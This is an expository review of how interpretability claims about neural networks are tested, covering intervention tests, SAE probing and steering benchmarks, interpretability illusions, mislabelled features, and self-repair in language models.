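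If a claim passes a test just as easily in a random network, where it is false, then the likelihood ratio is about 1 and passing is no evidence for the claim. This problem arises only in tests that use a flexible learned map, because the map can supply computation that the network lacks. Wang and colleagues needed no such map because they patched the outputs of whole attention heads, which the architecture defines.

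An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map improved roughly as the model did and approached perfect accuracy only once training was complete. The most powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Linear maps therefore seem to reveal something about the network. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They add that the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

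The restriction also assumes that networks store their variables linearly. There is some reason to expect this, since later layers begin by taking weighted sums and can easily use information in that form. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store their variables non-linearly.

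Geiger, Harding and Icard have a different reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can find in it, since the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation *explains* the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs not used to find the map.

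Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their maps did well on new sentences of the same kind, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. By contrast, Jing Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. But Geiger, Harding and Icard go too far when they suggest that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. This was true of one algorithm for the equality task, where accuracy stayed at about 50%, but the maps for the indirect-object task were easy enough to learn.

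Even linear maps can produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing later in the model reads this neuron. A separate number direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. With invented values, the gender neuron might be at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while the number direction is at −1 for both, which produces "is".

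Suppose a researcher patches from "the woman" into "the man" along a line halfway between the gender and number directions. The activations differ by 6 in gender and by 0 in number. The patch transfers only the part of the difference that lies along the line, which raises both values by 3. Gender goes from −3 to 0 and number goes from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The patch itself created this connection between gender and number, though the result makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

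Patching the gender neuron and the number direction separately would expose this mistake. Patching the gender neuron alone has no effect, and neither does patching the number direction alone, because both sentences have the same value along that direction. Testing on new sentences might not expose the mistake, because the neuron and the direction would keep behaving in the same way. In a real model, it is hard to know which two directions to separate.

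## Confirmation by usefulness

In an intervention test, the researcher who makes a claim usually also chooses which effect to measure. Some researchers would prefer a test from outside the field. They ask whether an interpretation lets people do or predict something they otherwise could not.

Sam Marks argued for this view in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025). He worries that an interpretability finding may be an illusion, or that it may be true but trivial. His example of an illusion is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier supposedly relied on. They looked convincing until 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that the maps looked just as convincing for a network with random weights. A finding that a rounding error made GPT-2's vector for "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long would be trivial, because nobody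 could use it.

Researchers now use random networks and similar controls to catch known illusions. But they have mostly invented such controls after a new kind of claim appeared, leaving a period when nobody knew how to check it. Marks therefore proposes testing a finding by using it to solve a problem whose goal has nothing to do with interpretability, and to solve it better than methods that involve no interpretation. The problem could be making a model more honest, but not finding the circuit for a behaviour. It can be a toy problem, but the comparison must be fair. A technique that uses honesty data to make a model more honest has to beat telling the model to be honest, showing it the same data as examples, and finetuning it on that data.

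In Bayesian terms, an illusory finding should rarely beat good alternatives, so a win has a high likelihood ratio. The size of that ratio depends on the alternatives. Marks and his colleagues wanted to train a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, although gender and profession were correlated in the labelled data. Their method, SHIFT, found units in a language model that seemed related to gender and ablated them. They compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that simply deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training worked about as well. He now worries that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion", and will keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion fails. The ablated units may still represent gender, but they may only respond to words such as "she",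 and the classifier's success gives little reason to prefer the first explanation.

### Concreteness and validation

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole field should judge its work partly by how useful it is. The paper calls work actionable if its insights guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. It rates such work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful.

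In 2021, for example, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLPs work like a memory that stores key-value pairs. They recommended no specific action, so Orgad and colleagues place this work low on both scales. Other researchers later used the idea to design methods for editing a model's weights, and tested the results, which puts their work high on both. According to the paper's companion website, most existing work is low on both.

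Both scales rate the action, not the explanation behind it, so an action could score highly even if the explanation were wrong. Orgad and colleagues partly address this with further criteria. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and finetuning, because comparing interpretability methods only with one another amounts to "grading on a curve". They also ask that an intervention on the named parts have the predicted effect, leave unrelated abilities intact and work in other settings. Much of the support for the explanation would then come from intervention tests, and usefulness would be an additional check.

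### Two readings of one neuron

An interpretation can also help people anticipate failures that nobody has seen yet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people could use interpretability to evaluate models in ways that benchmarks cannot, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A model might translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence does not specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and this translation uses the masculine. This may be because the masculine is the default in Spanish, or because the model associates doctors with men, which would be a bias.

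Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model write "el" when it is active. In the training data, which Lee and colleagues simplify for the example, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for exactly these people, so it could stand for "doctor" or for "man". More sentences of the same kind would never settle the matter, but the two readings make different predictions about other sentences, such as these:

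| English sentence | If the neuron stands for "doctor" | If the neuron stands for "man" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished his shift | Active: "el doctor" | Active: "el doctor" |
| The doctor finished her shift | Active: pushes the model towards "el doctor" | Inactive: allows "la doctora" |
| The nurse finished his shift | Inactive: no push towards "el enfermero" | Active: "el enfermero" |

Lee and colleagues note that both readings could be reproducible, and that only the readings' predictions about new kinds of data can show which one justifies an intervention. Ablating the neuron should reduce a bias if it stands for "doctor", but would make the model worse at translating sentences about men if it stands for "man". On sentences like those in the training data, ablation would make "el" less common under either reading, so an engineer who tested it only on such sentences could report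 success without learning what the neuron stands for.

The second reading also wouldn't rule out bias in the model. The sentence about the stethoscope doesn't mention a man, so if a neuron for "man" is active there, some earlier part of the network must have activated it. That part may have responded to the doctor's profession.

In a more ambitious version of the example, nobody has yet thought of gender bias in translation. Researchers notice that the model's representations of profession and gender are geometrically entangled, write test sentences that break the usual association, and find that the model fails on them. This would be strong evidence for their interpretation, since they used it to find the failure. The example is a thought experiment, and Lee and colleagues do not think current methods are ready for it. They rate SAEs, attention maps, probes and models built around expert-chosen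 concepts, and find that none clearly meets all three standards.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers have invested heavily in SAEs, which can be compared with simple methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attempt to find a practical task on which SAEs could at least compete with these methods. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model.

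The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained a harmful request but only asked, for instance, how many words it had. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capitals.

The team had reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, including numbers that match the labels only by coincidence in the training set. A probe limited to a few SAE entries has fewer chances to pick up such coincidences, so it might work better on unfamiliar prompts.

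The opposite happened. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 entries did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

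SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which the team removed before the comparison. Removing them may have favoured the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have relied on them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot misleading correlations about as well. They add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones even under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they still regarded SAEs as useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

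### Steering and the quality of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models, drawn from published labels of SAE entries. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The supervised methods learned from these examples, while the SAEs were already trained and labeled.

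The detection test included difficult negative examples, such as texts that used a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it towards a concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

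score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 for any of the three makes the score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing a concept into nonsensical text.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
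| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Linear probes were among the best at detection but steered even worse than SAEs. A direction can therefore be very useful for recognising a concept and almost useless for producing it, so a claim that a direction is useful needs to specify the task. Successful detection is evidence that the direction correlates with the concept, whereas successful steering is evidence that the model uses the direction.

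The last two rows show that labels caused much of the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose an entry, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained an entry that tracked the concept, but a different entry had the concept's label. Wu and colleagues accept that limitations of automatic labelling explain at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. However, choosing entries this way did not improve steering.

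Better labels did improve steering in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE entries with the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. They measured how often each entry was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and screened out entries that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. On the AxBench steering test, the entries from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench study, though prompting still scored higher.

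Leaving out the screening step made only a modest difference. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because the remaining steps used only correlations between activity and tags, yet still found entries that could steer the model towards the tagged topic.

Their comparison with LoRA is less secure. They took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. The new concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. They also selected the best matches, so their result shows how well a well-chosen, well-labelled entry can steer but is little evidence about a typical one. The result still undermines any inference from the AxBench scores that SAE entries are generally useless for steering.

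A more interpretable SAE is only slightly more likely to steer a model better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They scored interpretability by how well automated labels predicted activations, and steering as in AxBench. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time.

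Wang and colleagues then selected the entries that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These entries steered much better, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Their outline of the method indicates that this second analysis used the *improvement* in each SAE's steering score. SAEs that already steered well had less room to improve, which might have hidden a relationship. The first result is safer and is enough to show that a good score for predicting activations can't replace a test of steering.

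### What a loss leaves open

Smith and colleagues suggest two explanations for why SAEs did worse than the linear probe. The network may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the probe combines many other features. Or the network may have such a feature, and the SAE failed to learn it. The poor results with reconstructed activations show that the SAE lost something useful, but this could have been one important feature or small parts of many features.

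The probe's success, like any probe's, doesn't show that the network uses the information or stores it as one feature. The SAE's failure on harmful intent also isn't evidence against an entry labelled "coffee" in the same dictionary.

Wins are also more informative than losses. A supervised probe learns directly from examples of what it has to detect, so it can beat an SAE even if every SAE entry corresponds to a real feature. Suppose a dictionary of real features would beat simple methods on 20% of tasks, and a dictionary of artefacts on 2%. A win then multiplies the odds that the features are real by 10, while a loss multiplies them by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, which barely changes them. Ten independent losses would multiply the odds by about 0.13, lowering the probability that the features are real from 0.5 to 0.12, but a single win would cancel them out.

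The negative results so far are not all independent. The Google DeepMind study and AxBench both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection trained on Gemma 2 models, so a flaw in that collection could affect both. There has also been at least one positive result. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported that SAEs gave the best available trade-off when they stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. Smith and colleagues give this little weight because the concept is simple and SAEs probably capture it easily. That is a fair reason to doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability, which was the question they cared about, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the entry for regular expressions is real.

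### Useful tools and false stories

A tool can work even if the explanation behind it is false. Navigators can find their position at sea by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth, because the calculation depends only on where the stars appear in the sky. An explanation can also be true without being useful yet. As far as Marks knows, no truth serum based on neuroscience works better than alcohol, which people drank for thousands of years without knowing about neurons, but this isn't evidence that neuroscience is wrong about the brain.

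David Bau argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should follow their curiosity, since nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. The history of the memory account of MLPs supports him, because the account had no known applications in 2021. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable and want usefulness as one standard among others. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) suggests a compromise in which researchers explore freely for a limited time and then test their findings on a measurable task, so that they don't fool themselves.

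As with interventions, success at such a task supports an explanation only if a false one would probably have failed. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. If engineers can collect examples of a fault, they can train a probe or finetune the model directly, so an explanation adds little. Interpretability is more likely to prove useful when nobody has such examples, as when auditors search a model for a hidden objective that someone else deliberately trained into it.

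## Does an effect on behaviour confirm a feature's meaning?

An auditor who thinks she has found a direction for a hidden objective will probably steer the model along it and see whether the model starts to pursue that objective. Researchers agree that if it does, the direction can affect behaviour, but they disagree about how far this confirms her label.

Some researchers use steering to check feature labels. In 2024 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic turned features up and down to see whether the output changed as their labels suggested. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that this approach relies heavily on steering, because nobody can inspect millions of automated labels by hand.

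Hu and colleagues think an intervention can show a part's *causal relevance*, meaning that changing the part changes the behaviour, but does not by itself show its *causal role*, the operation it performs. Pulling out a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable doesn't represent music. Representing information is also not enough to make a part causally relevant. Neuroscientists can decode the category of a seen object from broad areas of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise it.

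An intervention can therefore have the expected effect even though the feature's label is wrong, or have no effect even though the label is right.

### An effect that the patch creates

The most discussed false positive comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They describe a tiny network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

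h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit correlates perfectly with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third passes the number from input to output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5 and patches hidden values from that run into a run on 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.

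| What she patches | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The halfway direction has length one and coefficients (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The projections on it are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The difference between the two runs comes entirely from h₁, but the patch adds half of it to h₂, where it affects the output. The patched network behaves exactly as if the researcher had found where it stores x. The misleading patch between gender and grammatical number, described earlier, works the same way.

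Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that an MLP between these two groups of heads contributed little. The researchers trained one direction inside this MLP, and another in the running list of numbers that all the layers add to (the *residual stream*), to transfer the position signal. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction of 100% means the two names have equal logits, and a larger one means the wrong name has the higher logit.

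| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that could not influence the output. Patching the whole MLP even helped the model slightly. This would be expected if the single-direction patch had opened a path that the network doesn't normally use. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, though there the researchers had to approximate the part that could not influence the output by finding directions that the name movers do not read. The trained direction was also similar to the one they calculated would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

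They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction inside it that changed the model's behaviour, even more strongly than before. Finding such a direction is therefore very weak evidence that the MLP had learned to represent name positions.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that one can edit a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it, and the same mechanism may explain why. They studied a popular method that makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention on a single direction can closely approximate many of these edits. When they removed the part of the direction that later steps ignore, almost none of the effect remained. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

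### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the results as facts about the geometry of representations and reject the word "illusion".

The test for illusions was first applied to h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the number, and it seems to reject the right answer. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the effect is only a fifth as large.

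This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, which makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues expected this rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it weakens it. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the halfway direction then passes too. When a network has a single output, that output depends on only one direction, so every patch that affects it has the same remainder. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

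Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch inside the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. They would have taken this as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can halve the logit difference by lowering a probability from only 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several parts, and that three parts with an effect of this size would together reverse the model's choice.

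Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the GPT-2 result above, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

The toy network's output can be written as x − x + x, which is two copies of x whose effects normally cancel, plus a third. On this description, the patch along the halfway direction disturbs the cancellation and so reveals something real about the weights. Makelov and colleagues accept this description of the toy network, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts contains such a cancelling pair.

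A label such as "represents the position of the name" is normally a claim about what happens when nobody intervenes. The worry is justified for that claim, since the network produces the expected output by a route it would not otherwise have used. But requiring high accuracy would have ruled out this example, as the residual-stream direction changed the model's choice in 74.8% of cases. The two sides have since worked together, with Geiger co-authoring the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

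### A direction for good and bad outcomes

Even a direction without this flaw may track something other than its label. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a direction that might represent *valence*, meaning how good or bad a situation is for whoever is in it. The accuracy of this label matters because people might use such a direction as an indicator of a model's welfare.

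The researchers had language models move through a maze described in text. In each episode, an unavoidable wind carried the model onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In some episodes, an announcement three moves earlier told the model where the wind would take it. Each of these episodes was paired with one that had the same wind but no announcement. In the main comparisons, a receipt then stated the score change as a number or in a sentence. The direction was the difference between the average activations for good and bad outcomes.

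Li and colleagues tested several predictions that should hold if this direction represents how good the outcome is. They grouped the predictions by the type of evidence each would provide: convergent, discriminant, nomological or causal. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, their main model.

| Evidence | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | The direction works equally well for numbers and sentences | It kept 87% of its above-chance accuracy when moved from numbers to sentences |
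| Discriminant | Once the model knows the outcome, the earlier announcement makes no difference | It kept 24% when moved from announced to unannounced episodes |
| Nomological | The gap between good and bad grows as the event approaches, and the direction helps predict future points | The gap grew, but the direction supplied only about 3% of the explained variation in future points |
| Causal | Steering changes actions, and removing the direction weakens the effect of the announcement | Steering changed 3.8% of actions, but removal hardly weakened the effect |

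The discriminant result is the strongest evidence against the label. Accuracy here is the chance that the direction ranks a good outcome above a bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 on announced episodes but 0.58 on unannounced ones, even though the receipts were identical. When the researchers rewrote the remembered announcement in finished transcripts, the average gap between good and bad outcomes reversed. Rewriting the report of where the model had landed changed the gap by less than a fifth.

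One could still call the direction a valence direction in some sense. On some theories, how good an outcome feels depends on what one expected, so the announcement should matter. But the result counts against the simpler claim that the direction measures the outcome itself, regardless of how the model learned of it.

A direction can pass a steering test without carrying most of the influence attributed to it. When the researchers shifted Qwen3-4B's activations along this direction by the same amount as a real announcement does, 3.8% of its actions changed, compared with at most 1% for each of eight control directions. But a real announcement changed about 41% of actions when the outcome was bad and about 24% when it was good. If this direction carried most of the announcement's influence, steering should have changed far more than 3.8%. Removing the direction also had little effect, lowering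 a measure of how differently the model acted after good and bad announcements only from 0.313 to 0.303.

Li and colleagues repeated the tests on a copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning to collect points in the maze. In this copy, the direction accounted for about 38% of the explained variation in future points. Removing it at three places in the network reduced the difference in behaviour by 19%, compared with 2% in the original model. So the direction is more strongly related to value in the trained copy, but it still responds to the announcement in both models.

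### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues studied SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, including several for coffee. One of these, in layer 18, responds to "coffee" and "espresso", and to the corresponding words in German and Japanese. Amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Suppressing it stopped the model from describing a Brazilian breakfast product as coffee.

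A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee" but also responds to "coffin". The researchers suppressed it while the model continued a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used alternatives such as "casket". The feature therefore seems to represent the token "coff", which begins both words. The label is wrong even though the feature's effects match what it responds to. Suppressing it in sentences about hot drinks could not have revealed the mistake, because "coffee" also begins with "coff".

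Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about cameras. A feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

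Different labels also may not correspond to different features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, including one about cafés and one about coffee's cultural significance. The researchers wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. If all five features make a model write about coffee, steering along any one of them would appear to confirm all five labels.

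A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on the strength of the steering. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only at twice that strength. A researcher who had tried only the weaker setting might have concluded that the feature represented soccer.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples do not indicate how common the problems are. The researchers also found abstract features whose labels matched both their activations and their effects, including one for regret and sadness. Still, the failures show that a feature's effect can agree perfectly with its activations while the label misdescribes both.

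### Side effects

The coffee study mostly looked for the effect that a label predicts. Looking for effects that the label rules out is equally informative. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, did this for four properties of a sentence: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated over 380,000 sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's properties exactly and could control how often the properties occurred together. They trained SAEs on two language models' activations on these sentences.

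The SAEs did well on measures based on correlation. Most features tracked only one property, although each property was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues then chose the feature with the greatest estimated influence on each property and steered along that feature. They measured the changes with probes in the last layer, which estimate the probability of each property.

Their measure of *selectivity* divides a feature's effect on its own property by the sum of its effects on the others:

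selectivity = |effect on its own property| / sum of |effects on other properties|

If a feature for positive sentiment changes the log-probability of positive sentiment by 2, past tense by 1 and news by 1, its selectivity is 1. In the smaller model, the simplest kind of SAE had an average selectivity of 0.30, so the unwanted effects added up to more than three times the intended one. The best feature scored 0.89. A low score can come from many small side effects, and the probes may pick up changes that would never appear in the text. But the side effects occurred even when the properties were almost unrelated in the training sentences, so they were not simply a result of the SAEs combining properties that usually appear together.

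Features that don't interact can still have side effects. Mueller and colleagues steered along two features at once and found that the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, but this does not make either feature selective. Suppose that steering for sentiment shifts sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, while steering for tense shifts sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 3. If steering for both shifts sentiment by 2.5 and tense by 4, the effects add exactly, but each feature still changes both properties.

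A side effect can even turn out to be the main effect. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied SAE features in Qwen3.6-27B that seem to distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. Steering along the best single feature was no use for making the model decline to answer only when it lacks the knowledge. Ablating 200 features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of the same size.

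Ablation made the model make up more answers, though the result had at first looked like better calibration. Vicentino had another model check the answers and found that, for things the original model knew about, ablation had raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of right ones from 8% to zero.

Random controls test whether it matters which features one removes, and here it did. They could not show that the change was an improvement, because removing the random sets revealed no more about accuracy than removing the chosen set. Vicentino concludes that the features form a circuit that induces hallucination. That label also needs testing, because removing features that help the model recall facts might produce the same pattern.

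### When other parts compensate

An intervention can also fail to have the effect that a correct label predicts, because other parts of the network compensate. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the "backup name movers" contribute little while the ordinary name-mover heads work, but copy the name when a researcher ablates the ordinary ones. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) measures it by comparing how much each later part contributes to the logit difference before and after the ablation. Here is a simplified case with invented numbers:

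| Part | Before | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 |
| Negative name movers | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Backup name movers | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The name movers contributed 3, but removing them lowers the total by only 1, because later parts make up for the other 2. Half of this compensation comes from the negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the name and now lower it less. In the real model, two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. So a part can compensate by opposing the ablated part less, even if it isn't a spare copy of that part.

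Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full range of the models' training data. Later parts of the model usually restored some but not all of the lost effect. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the later parts overcorrected. When that happens, removing a helpful head improves the result, and a researcher might conclude that the head was harmful.

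Some of the repair comes from a rescaling step rather than from any particular head or neuron. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales its activations according to their overall size. Suppose a head contributes (3, 0), the other parts contribute (1, 3), and the score is the first number of the total divided by the total's length. With the head, the total is (4, 3), its length is 5 and the score is 0.8. Ablating the head leaves (1, 3), whose length is about 3.16, so the score drops to 0.32. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the score would have dropped to 0.2. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair involves both this rescaling and small groups of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output but erase less of it after the ablation.

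The prediction that ablating a name mover will lower the name's score assumes that nothing else in the network will respond to the ablation. Hempel called this kind of assumption a proviso, and here it has failed.

Researchers can test this explanation by holding all later parts of the model at the values they had before the ablation. In the table, the negative and backup heads would stay at −1.5 and 0.5, and the total would drop to 0.5, showing the name movers' full contribution of 3. This test measures what the name movers normally contribute. The ordinary ablation measures how much the model depends on them when the rest of it can adjust, so its result can be small even when their normal contribution is large.

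Testing parts one at a time can produce a similar false negative even when no repair occurs. Wu and colleagues looked for the name's position in the layer where this information emerges. They could not transfer the position by patching a direction in any single attention head, but patching a direction in the heads' combined output transferred it in about 48% of cases.

Self-repair also limits what one can conclude from removing the valence direction. Other parts of the network may have carried the same information or adjusted to its loss, so Li and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the places they tested. Their other evidence doesn't have this weakness, because self-repair wouldn't explain why the direction responds so strongly to the announcement.

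### Predictions that separate rival meanings

An intervention can support one meaning of a feature over another only if the two meanings predict different results. Suppose a researcher suppresses a feature labelled "references to coffee" and considers three possible meanings for it.

| What the model is about to write | If it means coffee | If it means the letters "coff" | If it means hot drinks |
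|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee", in a text about breakfast | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| "Coffin", in a text about a funeral | No change | Less likely | No change |
| "Café", in a French text about breakfast | Less likely | No change | Less likely |
| "Tea", in a text about breakfast | No change | No change | Less likely |

The first test has the same result under all three meanings, so it cannot help to choose between them. Ronge and colleagues ran the second test, and the result favoured the letters as the feature's meaning. The third test also separates the letters from the other two meanings, but only the fourth can distinguish coffee from hot drinks.

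A claim about a part's role should also predict where its effect appears. A feature for the letters "coff" should have an effect mainly just before a word that begins with them. A feature for coffee should also affect steps that never mention coffee, such as working out whether a drink will keep someone awake. If a part is labelled as supplying information to the name movers, changing it should first alter their attention, and the output should change only as a result.

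The size of the effect is a further test, which weak labels often fail. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered a model along selected SAE features while it answered multiple-choice questions, using strengths of one, two and four standard deviations. The shift in the margin between answers grew at each step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features. Selecting features for their apparent relevance made this steady growth only slightly more common.

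A self-driving system provides a more encouraging example. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images, for instance by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how much each SAE feature responded. Separately, it amplified the same features and measured the change in braking. Features that responded more strongly to an edit tended to increase braking more when amplified. This agreement would be unlikely if the features were unrelated to what the edits changed.

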